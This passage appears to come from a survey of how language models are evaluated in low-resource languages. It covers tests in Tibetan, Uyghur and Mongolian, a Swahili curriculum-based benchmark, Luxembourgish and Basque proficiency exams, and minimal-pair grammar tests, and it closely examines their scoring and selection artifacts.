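*MiLiC-Eval* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and traditional-script Mongolian. Its vocabulary questions, taken from Wiktionary, give a word and four possible meanings. The wrong meanings belong to words of the same part of speech, so a model cannot use part of speech to rule them out, as it could in the fill-the-gap questions. Several other tasks share the same texts. For example, native speakers translated a set of dialogues into each language, and models had to answer questions about a dialogue, choose its next line or translate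 it. Because these tasks use the same dialogues, a model's better score on one of them cannot be due to an easier text.

*MiLiC-Eval* reports roughly the opposite of the textbook result. Open models recognised words and topics reasonably well, but their grasp of syntax was shallow, and they struggled to write coherent and grammatical sentences. However, the researchers judged syntax largely through writing tasks, such as translating and composing headlines, and scored the output by its overlap with a reference text. Picking the one unscrambled sentence from four is much easier than writing a sentence. As Qwen2.5 models increased in size, their scores for classifying texts by topic rose quickly, while their scores for translating the same texts rose slowly. A claim such as "models are good at syntax but weak at meaning" therefore needs to specify the task.

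Scores also depend heavily on the script. Averaged over all nine tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 66.8 in Mongolian and none of the other models reached 30. GPT-4.1 scored 27.2, compared with 72.0 in Uyghur. One cause may be how models divide text into tokens. GPT-4.1 needs an average of 432 tokens for a sentence in the traditional script, eight times as many as for the same sentence in Cyrillic. So a good score on the Cyrillic textbook questions is weak evidence that a model would serve Mongolian speakers in China well. Minggad, Xiao and Sun (2026) also report a severe gap between the two scripts in a test of Mongolian cultural knowledge.

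For *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) scanned official proficiency-test materials for Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, had linguists correct the text, and made two tasks from it. In one, a model reads a Chinese expression and chooses its equivalent in the language being tested. The other has 100 questions on grammar, logic and reading, written entirely in that language.

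In Mongolian, Gemini 3 Flash matched 97.0% of the Chinese expressions correctly but gave the right answer to only 34 of the 100 Mongolian-only questions. That was the best score of the 14 models, which averaged 26%, about what guessing would give. The models may be able to match Mongolian phrases to Chinese ones without knowing the grammar, but the questions themselves could also be at fault. Errors left over from scanning the traditional script, or a faulty answer key, could push every model down to chance. Gemini 3 Flash can evidently read a good deal of Mongolian, since it correctly answered 71% of the knowledge questions that the team had translated from Chinese. It also correctly answered 83% of the corresponding grammar and reading questions in Tibetan. Giving the 100 questions to a few Mongolian speakers would show whether the questions work, but Li and colleagues report no such trial.

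### Turning Kenyan school materials into questions

Lelièvre and colleagues want to know whether models could write "decodable" texts in Swahili, where such texts are scarce. Children learning to read use these texts, which contain only the letters and sounds they have already learned. The researchers plan three tests, starting with the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark. The second will test whether a model can identify the words that a child cannot yet read, and the third whether it can write a decodable text.

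The Swahili material comes from eleven sources: six pupils' books and teachers' guides, three Kenyan curriculum documents, and two grammars for learners. The English material comes from seven, including the national curriculum for England and the mark schemes of official school tests. Every question is assigned to one of nine areas of language and one of seven school levels. The areas include letters and sounds, word forms, sentence structure, word meaning, style, and the terminology of grammar. The levels range from pre-primary to beyond Grade 5 and show when the curriculum first introduces a fact, which may differ from how hard the question is.

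Five automated stages turn the sources into a draft test:

1. A language model reads one source at a time and lists the facts about the language that it contains, each with a word-for-word example, a page reference and a school level.
2. The model merges the lists. If two books give the same fact, it keeps one entry and records both. If they place it at different levels, the curriculum outranks the teacher's guide.
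3. It writes one or two candidate questions for each fact, either multiple-choice or requiring an answer of one to three words.
4. It checks every candidate against 15 rules and marks duplicates.
5. A script selects the final candidates, using the answers of ten language models.

Many of the rules are meant to prevent shortcuts. For example, a question must not ask which part of *atakaa* marks the future, because the answer, *-ta-*, is visible in the word. It can instead ask for the third-person future of *-soma* ("read"), so that the model being tested has to produce *atasoma*. Another rule requires the model writing the questions to look at the options without the question and rewrite them if the right answer still stands out. This rule should have caught the stray punctuation in the Mongolian word-order questions.

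After the automated stages, human experts read every remaining question. The numbers fell as follows:

| | Swahili | English |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate questions | 307 | 377 |
| Of these, answered correctly by all ten models | 85 | 217 |
| Left after automatic selection | 150 | 140 |
| Left after expert review | 135 | 137 |

A pedagogy expert dropped 12 of the 150 Swahili questions and corrected nine. A native speaker who specialises in early literacy then dropped three more and edited ten, mostly by adding correct answers that the automated stages had missed. One reviewer checked the English questions, dropping three and rewriting seven. Some of the rejected questions gave away their own answer despite the rules, and others had more than one defensible answer or tested linguistic expertise that a teacher would not need.

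The selection script removed every question that all ten models had answered correctly, since such questions can't distinguish one model from another. A model that scores 50% probably knows more than half of what the schoolbooks contain, because the test leaves out many of the easiest facts. The script also removed many more easy questions in English than in Swahili, which complicates comparing scores between the two languages.

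Lelièvre and colleagues point out that the models rank in exactly the same order on the selected questions as on the full pool. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every model in the panel had correctly answered 217 of the 237 questions that the script removed in English, and removing those questions lowers each model's score equally. The choice of panel also made little difference, which is better evidence. The researchers repeated the selection 45 times, leaving out a different pair of models each time, and on average a selected question was chosen again in about 90% of the runs.

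Selection may also put the ten panel models at a slight disadvantage. The script removed the easiest questions, all of which these models had answered correctly, while a weak model outside the panel might have got some of them wrong.

### Scores by model size

A program reads the letter from each multiple-choice answer. Three language models from different companies mark the short answers by majority vote. They accept only the listed answers, ignoring differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, so a correct but unlisted synonym counts as wrong. All three agreed on 97% of the short answers about Swahili, which shows that they apply the lists consistently, but a gap in a list would affect all three in the same way.

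Lelièvre and colleagues tested 121 models on Swahili and 119 on English. They grouped the models by the smallest kind of device that could run them, and put models whose weights are not public in the cloud group:

| Where the model can run | Average, Swahili | Average, English |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 79% | 91% |
| Workstation | 41% | 61% |
| Phone or tablet | 24% | 47% |

The workstation group has only four models and the phone group eleven, so their averages are rough. Some questions have no answer options, so random guessing would score below 25%. The 24% therefore can't be taken as the chance level.

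The best models score close to 100% on this test, with GPT-5.4 answering 97.8% of the Swahili questions correctly. But a school without reliable internet needs a model that runs on its own devices. Among the models small enough for a phone or tablet, Qwen3.5 9B scored highest, at 51.9%, followed by Gemma 4 E2B at 40.7%. They would probably do worse on an actual phone, because the researchers tested nearly all the models at full precision, while a phone needs a compressed version.

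Models of the same size can score very differently. On the Swahili questions, Gemma 3 12B scored 39.3% and its successor, Gemma 4 12B, scored 65.7%. Gemma 3 was in the selection panel and Gemma 4 12B was not, which may account for a little of the difference, but probably not for most of the 26 points. If small models continue to improve at this rate, the scores in the table will soon be out of date.

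There is no formal human baseline. From discussions with experts, Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that a trained Swahili teacher in the lower primary grades would score about 80% to 90%. If that is right, the strongest models do better than teachers. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the instructions for writing the questions, under which any fluent Swahili speaker should be able to answer all of them. If trained teachers would miss 10% to 20%, either some questions require more than fluency, such as remembering a grammatical term, or some of the accepted answers are wrong or incomplete. Testing a group of teachers on the 135 questions would take little time and would help distinguish between these explanations.

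### Knowing Swahili and knowing about it

The main objection to the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark is that its questions are in English. They test facts about Swahili, but never require a model to read a Swahili paragraph or write a Swahili sentence. Much of this information is available in English, including in the two learners' grammars among the sources, so a model could in principle do well after training on very little Swahili text.

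Lelièvre and colleagues chose to ask the questions in English for two reasons. If a question about Swahili grammar is itself in Swahili, a model may fail because it misread the question or didn't follow the instructions, and nobody can distinguish this from ignorance of the grammar. In the terms used earlier, English questions bring *u* (understanding) close to 1, so the score depends on *k*, which here means knowledge about Swahili. Some real tools would also work this way, with a teacher giving instructions in English and receiving material in Swahili.

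This solves the problem of interpreting a wrong answer, but it is still unclear what a right answer shows. Lelièvre and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of formal competence, citing Mahowald and colleagues for the term. But knowing a fact about a language is metalinguistic knowledge, which *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) distinguishes from surface grammatical knowledge. Lelièvre and colleagues say that their test establishes whether a model knows a linguistic fact, and that a model could pass without being able to apply it.

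The objection is more serious for some questions than for others. The question about *ukanusho*, the Swahili term for negation, tests only school terminology. Producing *atasoma* from its parts is much closer to using the language. A model might still assemble the word from a memorised rule, but it would have to get the form right. The researchers put terminology questions under a separate heading, so they could report scores with and without them. However, they advise against interpreting the separate scores because each heading has too few questions.

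The English half of the test provides some evidence for the objection. Ministral 3 8B, a small model, scored 42.3% on questions about English. Even small models now write mostly grammatical English, so Ministral is unlikely to fail at more than half of English grammar.

Selection is part of the explanation. Ministral was one of the ten panel models, so it had answered all 217 discarded easy questions correctly. Counting those, it still missed about a quarter of the original pool of questions drawn from English school materials. This is probably mainly because it lacked explicit knowledge about English, such as how many sounds a spelling represents or what a construction is called, rather than because its command of English is poor. The same could be true of some models that score badly on Swahili, so a low score alone does not prove that a model writes bad Swahili.

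Lelièvre and colleagues also note that scores rise with model size, and correctly take this as consistent with measuring a real capability. But scores on most tests rise with model size, including tests of history and mathematics, so the pattern cannot show which capability is involved.

They accept that asking the questions in English makes the task easier, and say that the scores should be read as an upper bound on what models would achieve if the same questions were in Swahili. This is probably right for most models, particularly small ones that read Swahili badly, but it may not hold for every question. Romanou and colleagues found that models often recalled regional facts only when the question was in the local language, and the same could be true of terms that Kenyan children learn in Swahili. The scores are also an upper bound only with respect to the language of the questions. The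 researchers ran each model with a single group of settings, and they say that other settings, or more time to reason, might raise some scores.

Lelièvre and colleagues plan to translate the same questions into Swahili, and using both versions would reveal more than using either alone. A model that answered well in English but badly in Swahili would probably know the grammar but have trouble reading the questions. A model that did badly in both would probably not know the grammar. Neither version would show whether the model can write correct Swahili, which the third planned test is meant to measure.

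Testing what models write is difficult because someone has to judge the result. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) tested models as language tutors in ten African languages, including Swahili. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use dictionary entries to write conversations between a student and a tutor, and had GPT-5.2 judge other models' replies. One of the four criteria was whether the language was correct and culturally authentic. Tutoring conversations are closer to classroom use than questions asking for a grammatical term, but the scores are only as reliable as Gemini's and GPT-5.2's command of each language. Native speakers checked a random sample of 100 conversations per language.

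Schools sometimes need a model that knows about the language. For example, a teacher might ask in English why a Swahili adjective takes a particular prefix. The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark may predict quite well which models can explain this, but it is a less certain guide to which models can write a story for a Grade 1 class.

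## Official language exams given to models

Proficiency exams are written in the language being tested and designed to test whether a candidate can use it rather than recite its rules. They therefore avoid the main weakness of the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark, whose questions about Swahili are in English. Researchers have given models official exams in Luxembourgish and Basque. The Basque results also show how a model with better language ability compares with one that has more knowledge.

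### What changes when a model sits the exam

Most European language exams use a scale of six levels, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery). A candidate usually takes the exam for one level, which tests reading, listening, writing and speaking with an examiner. No exam can cover a whole language, so examiners assume that someone who has one skill probably has related ones. For example, a candidate who usually picks the right preposition on paper can probably also produce it in conversation. This is a fair assumption about people, who learn these skills together, but a model may be good at one and bad at another.

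*Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (Lothritz and Cabot, 2025) tested 45 models on exams from Luxembourg's national language institute. The 630 questions cover vocabulary, grammar, reading and listening, with about 26 questions on each skill at each proficiency level. The exams are not public, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

Lothritz and Cabot had to change the exams in several ways. Some of the original questions required candidates to supply a missing word. One of the researchers, who speaks Luxembourgish at a native level, turned these into multiple-choice questions. Recognising a correct form is easier than producing it, and the difficulty now depends partly on how tempting the wrong options are. In the listening section, which Lothritz and Cabot call conversation comprehension, the models read a transcript, so fast speech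 and unfamiliar accents no longer matter. The test does not cover writing or speaking.

The English instructions tell the model to fill a gap by writing out one of the options. In the printed example, the director is proud (*houfereg*) of "our performance", and the model has to choose the preposition from *iwwert*, *fir*, *mat* and *op*. The answer is *op*. A model that has seen very little Luxembourgish could get this right from German, where "proud of" is *stolz auf* and *auf* is the counterpart of *op*. German speakers who sit the exam have the same advantage.

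### Scores by level and by skill

Guessing gives a higher score on this exam than the usual 25%, because 152 of the 310 comprehension questions are true-or-false. If the other comprehension questions have three or four options, guessing gives a score of about 40% on comprehension. If the vocabulary and grammar questions all have four options, as the printed examples do, it gives about 32% on the whole exam.

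| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.3% | 92.3% | 81.6% | 88.4% | 77.1% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3% | 83.7% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 85.6% | 79.6% | 84.8% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.4% | 90.4% | 60.2% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 39.4% | 49.5% | 59.8% | 56.2% | 47.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 54.8% | 41.3% | 38.8% | 45.5% | 38.1% | 34.0% |

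GLM-4 9B had the highest average score, 42%, of the 22 models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). No other model in this group reached 39%, so most of them did little better than guessing. GPT-4o mini was almost level with the best models at A1 and A2 but far behind from B1 upwards, so a test for beginners would not have shown this gap.

Most models scored higher at B2 than at B1, although B2 is harder for people. Lothritz and Cabot attribute this to surprisingly good results on the B2 reading questions, which they can't explain. However, their detailed figures suggest that the B1 reading scores are too low, rather than the B2 ones too high. Claude's B1 total leaves only 10 correct answers for the 26 reading questions, although it answered 74 of the other 77 questions correctly. It got 23 reading questions right at A2 and 22 at B2. Five other leading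 models, including the much weaker GPT-4o mini, also got only 10 or 11 of the B1 reading questions right.

A faulty answer key or a scoring error is a more likely reason than their Luxembourgish for models of such different ability all stopping at the same point. Counting Claude's correct answers by skill also gives ten more than counting them by level, and the whole difference is in comprehension. Without the reading questions, Claude would score 96% at B1, and would again score higher at B1 than at B2. LIST (2025), the research institute where Lothritz and Cabot work, reported a sharp drop in performance at B1 and B2 when it announced a public leaderboard based on the exams. Such an error may account for some of the drop at B1.

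DeepSeek-R1 also answered all 51 vocabulary and grammar questions correctly at C2, which is odd because it got only 58% of the grammar questions right at B2 and 64% at C1. Lothritz and Cabot don't comment on this. Until somebody explains the perfect score, it is weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is the best model at advanced Luxembourgish.

The scores by skill are as follows:

| Model | Vocabulary | Grammar | Reading | Conversation |
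|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 81.8% | 88.4% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5% | 73.9% | 84.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 71.5% | 84.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 55.2% | 72.9% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.5% | 43.6% | 62.6% | 53.5% |
| GLM-4 9B | 50.3% | 24.8% | 51.6% | 48.4% |

Lothritz and Cabot conclude that grammar is the hardest skill. The comparison with vocabulary is sound if both kinds of question have four options. GLM-4 got half the vocabulary questions right, but on grammar it did no better than guessing. The comparison with comprehension is less certain, because a guess is more likely to be right on a true-or-false question. After correction for guessing, GPT-4o scores 0.62 on grammar and about 0.71 on comprehension, so grammar is still harder for it, while Claude scores about 0.75 on both.

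Grammar questions are hard partly because the options often look almost the same. A question about skating on frozen ponds has the options *zougefruer*, *zougefruerene*, *zougefruerenen* and *zougefréieren*. The second and third differ only in a final *n*, which Luxembourgish drops before most consonants. Standard German has no such rule, so a model can't use German to choose between them.

Idioms and words that exist only in Luxembourgish are hard for models for a similar reason. Claude got 89% of the vocabulary questions about verbs right but only 43% of the 21 about idioms, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 84% and 33%. Of the six questions on words unique to Luxembourgish, Claude got three right and Gemini one. With so few questions on idioms and unique words, the exact percentages mean little. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on both types, but that may partly reflect its perfect C2 score.

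Newer models have improved unevenly. Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025), in *LuxIT*, ran GPT-5 on the same exams and compared its scores with GPT-4o's from the revised study, which Lothritz, Cabot and Bernardy (2026) published under the original title. GPT-5 averaged 84.1% and GPT-4o 79.2%. The largest gain was at C1, where GPT-5 scored 87.5% and GPT-4o 74.0%. GPT-5 still scored only 64.4% at C2. It scored 78.6% at B1, well below its A2 and B2 scores, so the apparent fault in the B1 reading questions may remain.

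### Fifteen models far below chance

In Lothritz and Cabot's study, all 15 models with between 15 and 200 billion parameters scored far below chance overall, and most of the small models beat them. Mixtral 8x7B answered two of the 630 questions correctly, while random guessing would get about 200 right.

In reading, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 50.3%, the 70-billion version 2.6% and the 405-billion version 62.6%. The 70-billion version is very unlikely to be worse at Luxembourgish than the 8-billion version, since it is a larger model from the same company and generation.

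A model with no ability in a language should still score about as well as chance. Guessing would have earned about 76 correct answers on the 152 true-or-false questions, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got only three right. Choosing the wrong answer that consistently would require the ability to tell which answer was right. It is much more likely that most of the model's replies did not count as answers.

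Lothritz and Cabot required models to write out the chosen option and nothing else. They corrected small typing errors but treated a reply as invalid if it differed too much from every option or could match more than one. A model that explained its choice, or wrote "true" in English where the option was in Luxembourgish, might have lost the point even when its answer was right.

The measured score is then the share of replies accepted multiplied by the accuracy of the accepted replies. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got about 12% of the questions right, and the 8-billion-parameter version about 39%. If the larger model's accepted replies were right at least 39% of the time, matching the smaller model's score, then at most about 31% of its replies were accepted (0.12/0.39).

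Some small models show the same problem on single exams. Gemma 2 9B scored 39.8% at B1, 0.0% at B2 and 37.1% at C1. Random guessing would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting all 112 B2 questions wrong, and the model scored far higher on the harder C1 exam, so a lack of Luxembourgish does not explain the zero.

Lothritz and Cabot report that many of the mid-sized models also wrote better Luxembourgish headlines and descriptions than models with higher exam scores, which fits this explanation. But they do not say how many replies they rejected, and they print none of them. They do not explain the low scores either, and conclude only that the exams are not an adequate method for models of this size. The evidence for rejected answers is therefore strong but indirect. It also does not explain why the problem affected a whole range of sizes, across models from several companies,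 when every model got the same prompt. Perhaps the researchers ran the mid-sized models on a different system that cut off or altered their replies. Counting the invalid replies and reading a few dozen of them would probably show what caused the low scores.

Training experiments by Valline and colleagues provide further evidence that the answer format matters. They had a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 write instructions and answers in Luxembourgish, based on news and Wikipedia articles, and trained 14 small models on about 209,000 of these pairs. Twelve of the models then did better on the exams, and the average gain across all 14 was 5.4 points. Ministral 3 3B gained the most, rising from 25.8% to 46.8%. Its reading score rose from 12.8% to 43.6%, and its conversation score from 18.6% to 44.5%.

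The large gains in comprehension scores may not reflect better comprehension, because guessing alone would score about 40%. Ministral started far below that level and ended just above it, so it may have learned little more than how to give a valid answer. Its vocabulary score rose from 38.8% to 54.7%, which is better evidence that it learned some Luxembourgish, because both figures are well above the 25% expected from guessing.

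The results of the two models that got worse support the same conclusion. Gemma 3 1B fell from 35.7% to 13.7%, and Valline and colleagues suspect that the training made it forget some of what it knew. But even a model that had forgotten all its Luxembourgish would score about a third by guessing, so it must also have stopped giving acceptable answers. Valline and colleagues also conclude that adapting to a format and learning more of the language are separate effects.

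Grammar improved least, and only Ministral gained more than ten points. After training, GLM-4 9B (a newer version than the one Lothritz and Cabot tested) scored 74.6% on vocabulary and 42.8% on grammar.

### The Basque exams

Etxaniz and colleagues introduced EusProficiency in the same paper as the Latxa models. It contains 5,169 questions from the exams for EGA, the official C1 certificate in Basque. The questions average 50 characters and cover topics such as grammar, vocabulary and spelling. Nobody could produce a test like this by translating an English one, because a question about a Basque word ending has no English equivalent.

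All the questions come from the first qualifying test, which was already multiple-choice, so the researchers did not have to invent wrong options as Lothritz and Cabot did. But a good score on it is not equivalent to a C1 certificate, because assessment at that level also covers writing. Azurmendi, Arregi and Lopez de Lacalle (2025), in *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning*, released a collection of C1 essays for training models to mark them.

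Etxaniz and colleagues built three more native tests alongside EusProficiency. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with the largest Latxa model, which is Llama 2 70B with further training on Basque text:

| Test | Content | Questions | Latxa 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusProficiency | C1 language exam | 5,169 | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| EusReading | Long reading passages from the same exams | 352 | 50.6% | 75.9% |
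| EusTrivia | General knowledge, partly about the Basque Country | 1,715 | 62.5% | 73.1% |
| EusExams | Exams for jobs in public services | 16,774 | 51.9% | 70.2% |

Latxa beat GPT-4 Turbo by four points on proficiency but scored lower on every other test. With more than 5,000 questions, the four-point lead is too large to be luck, but it might come from how the models were scored. Etxaniz and colleagues scored Latxa by the probability it gave each option and GPT-4 Turbo by the answer it wrote. If this difference lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by a few points on every test, it could account for the whole lead. It could not easily explain why Latxa was four points ahead on proficiency but 11 behind on trivia.

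The trivia results by subject also suggest a split between language and knowledge. In mathematics and computing, GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.7% and Latxa 46.6%. In language and literature, Latxa led by 70.3% to 66.9%. Latxa's lead is about ten questions out of roughly 290, so on its own it could be luck.

EusReading does not fit this split neatly. Reading comprehension is mostly language ability, yet Latxa lost by 25 points, more than on any of the knowledge tests. One possible reason is length, since the passages and questions average 5,340 characters and the prompt also included a worked example with its own passage. By a rough estimate, two such passages in Basque would exceed Latxa's 4,096-token training context. The model may have understood the sentences but handled so much text poorly. Llama 2's weaker reasoning could also have held it back. Either way, an exam of short questions tests a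 narrower language ability than someone needs to follow a long article.

### When proficiency and knowledge disagree

A year later, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, used the same tests on newer models. They trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on Basque text together with English instructions, and compared them with the untrained originals:

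| Test | 8B, original | 8B, Basque-trained | 70B, original | 70B, Basque-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusProficiency | 34.1% | 52.8% | 43.6% | 68.0% |
| EusReading | 49.7% | 59.7% | 72.2% | 79.0% |
| EusTrivia | 45.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 74.2% |
| EusExams | 46.2% | 56.0% | 63.3% | 71.6% |
| MMLU in Basque (translated) | 50.4% | 57.0% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

The small Basque-trained model beat the original 70B model by nine points on proficiency, although the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters. On translated MMLU, the larger model led by more than 11 points. This is the same pattern as in 2024, with different models. This time the researchers scored both models by probability on most tests, so the scoring difference that complicated the comparison between Latxa and GPT-4 Turbo is not a problem here.

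Training the 70B model on Basque text raised its EusProficiency score by 24 points and its translated MMLU score by less than half a point. In a model of this size, EusProficiency clearly measures something learned from Basque text that translated MMLU hardly measures. The 8B model's MMLU score rose by nearly seven points, perhaps because before this training it often failed to understand the questions, as Kang and colleagues' small model did in Swahili.

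The training data included instructions as well as Basque text, so some of the gains may come from the models handling the questions better. But that should have helped on MMLU too. The 70B model's EusTrivia score also rose by 12 points, probably because models learn about Basque culture from Basque text, as the BertaQA results suggested.

These reversals show that Basque tests don't all measure the same general quality at different levels of difficulty. If they did, a better model would do better on all of them, apart from luck and differences in scoring. EusProficiency and MMLU rank the original 70B model and the Basque-trained 8B model in opposite orders, so someone choosing between the two would pick a different model depending on the test.

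Reversals are not inevitable, however. The strongest models in the 2025 study came in the same order on all five tests:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B, Basque-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EusProficiency | 81.6% | 74.3% | 68.0% |
| EusReading | 87.4% | 84.4% | 79.0% |
| EusTrivia | 84.6% | 80.7% | 74.2% |
| EusExams | 82.7% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| MMLU in Basque (translated) | 79.6% | 76.7% | 68.9% |

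Here MMLU alone would have been enough to rank the three models. Claude had also overtaken Latxa, the specialised Basque model, on the Basque exam itself, so Latxa's 2024 advantage over a leading commercial model did not last. The two kinds of test seem most likely to rank two models differently when one has had extra training in the language and the other has more general ability. Model size is not a reliable guide to ability in a small language either. According to Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8*, Gemini 3 Flash outperforms the larger Gemini 3 Pro in Irish.

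When the two rankings disagree, which one users should prefer depends on what they need. Someone who wants help understanding the rules of the Basque health service needs correct facts, and the original 70B model beat the Basque-trained 8B model on EusExams by seven points. Someone who wants a letter checked for mistakes has more reason to look at the proficiency score, although choosing the right form from four options tests only part of what correcting a text requires. For most uses, both knowledge and proficiency matter, and the scores do not measure how much a gain in one is worth to a Basque speaker compared with a gain in the other. Measuring this takes evidence from outside the tests, such as the votes on models' answers that Sainz and colleagues collected from Basque speakers.

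## Controlled tests of grammar

A model can fail an exam question for reasons other than grammar, such as misreading the instructions. Researchers test grammar more precisely with minimal pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in a single feature.

### How a minimal pair works

A controlled test of grammar compares two sentences such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out". A tester computes the probability that the model gives each sentence, and counts the model as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. The words before the verb contribute equally to both probabilities, so only the verb and the words after it affect the comparison. If a model gives "remain" a probability of 0.02 and the words after it 0.10, the product is 0.002. If it gives "remains" 0.0004 and the words after it 0.05,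 the product is 0.00002, so the grammatical sentence is 100 times as probable. The score is the share of pairs that the model gets right, and random guessing would score 50% on average.

Both sentences in a pair describe the same facts, so factual knowledge doesn't help. The model gets no instructions and writes no reply, so it can't lose points over the format of its answers, as Lothritz and Cabot's mid-sized models apparently did. And since one sentence in each pair breaks a single known rule, a low score shows which rule the model has trouble with, whereas a wrong answer in an exam could just as well come from an unfamiliar word.

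The comparison is fair only if the two sentences have the same meaning. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) that a sentence's probability depends on how often people express its message as well as on its grammar. GPT-2, an early model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge" because people write about one moon far more often than about several. Pairing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" avoids this problem.

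### Pairs in 101 languages

*BLiMP* (2019), an English collection, has 67 types of sentence pair, with 1,000 pairs of each type. A program generated the pairs from linguists' templates, and crowd workers checked the results. Templates make it easy to produce many pairs, but the sentences can be stilted and limited to a small vocabulary, and linguists have to write new templates for each language. *RuBLiMP* (2024) lists the alternatives: translating English templates, collecting examples from linguistics papers, or altering real sentences.

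*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 128,000 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. Each pair consists of a real sentence and a copy in which a program replaced the verb with a form that does not agree with its subject in number, person or gender. The real sentences come from texts that linguists had already annotated for grammar.

The main difficulty is making sure that the altered sentence is wrong. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and in the annotated texts it did so 84% of the time when the subject came first. Marking the singular as an error would penalise a model for correct Turkish. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs agree in each language and dropped the cases where agreement is clearly optional. They kept the pairs where they had too few sentences to tell. The counts confirmed at least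 one kind of compulsory agreement in 87 of the 101 languages. Every pair in the other 14 depends on an unconfirmed rule, and people only spot-checked the pairs in the benchmark.

The best large models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged 90.2%. On the 70 tested languages that have a Goldfish model, a small model trained on at most a gigabyte of text in a single language, the Goldfish models did slightly better, averaging 93.8% against 93.2% for Gemma and 92.6% for Llama. Models that small know very little about the world, so their scores are good evidence that the test separates grammar from knowledge. The scores also suggest that the test is easy, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it "fairly simple".

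*BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation or a question. On Icelandic, six models averaged 66.7% on polarity items and 86.4% on agreement. EuroLLM 9B got 6.4% of the 47 polarity pairs right, which is far below chance, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain its score. Without EuroLLM, the gap is still clear, at 78.7% against 90.1%.

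Probability scores can also depend on factors unrelated to grammar. Jumelet and colleagues found that models chose wrongly more often when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the incorrect one. *Copy First, Translate Later* notes that some pairs in LINDSEA, a collection that includes Indonesian, test which sentence is more plausible rather than which is grammatical.

### Grammar scores after post-training

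Companies turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Most of the text used for this is in a few major languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) examined how post-training affects models' grammatical ability. The study tested base and post-trained models from six families on 121,305 MultiBLiMP pairs in all 101 languages.

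They scored every model in four ways. Three compare the probabilities of the two sentences: on their own, after an English sentence naming the language, or after a similar sentence in the language itself ("This is a sentence in German", in German). The fourth asks the model in English which sentence is grammatically correct and requires it to reply with 1 or 2. For the largest model in each family, the averages were:

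| Method | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, no introduction | 81.85% | 78.32% |
| Probability, introduction in English | 83.57% | 80.13% |
| Probability, introduction in the tested language | 83.98% | 80.61% |
| Question in English | 70.06% | 69.60% |

Post-training lowered the probability scores by about 3.5 points. Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages lose the most, but this depends on how one measures the loss. The table below groups the languages by how much text they have in Common Crawl and uses the probability scores without an introduction. The last column divides the loss by how far the base model scored above chance.

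| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.85% | 94.51% | 3.34 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.86% | 89.94% | 3.92 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.21% | 79.00% | 4.21 | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.31% | 62.53% | 2.78 | 18% |

The languages with the least text lost the fewest percentage points. The claim that they lost the most holds only when the loss is measured as a share of the models' accuracy above chance. That measure is reasonable, since a model at 65% has just 15 points to lose before it is only guessing. Chen and Jumelet's analysis of individual pairs is stronger evidence. Among pairs that the base model had got right by the same margin, the odds of losing a pair were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the group with the least text as in the group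 with the most.

The bottom group also differs from what most people mean by low-resource languages. It includes Wolof and Nigerian Pidgin, but also extinct languages such as Hittite and Gothic. Basque and Kazakh are in the second group from the top, and Irish and Welsh are in the third. Some languages have very few pairs (Irish has 28 and Tupinambá nine), yet every language counts equally in the averages.

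Post-training may not make models worse at grammar in practice. Gemma 4 31B's score fell the most, from 85.6% to 76.1%. Its base version preferred "Many details remain to be worked out", while its post-trained version preferred "remains". Yet a current assistant seems unlikely to write "Many details remains". When Chen and Jumelet instead asked the model which sentence was correct, Gemma 4 lost only two points.

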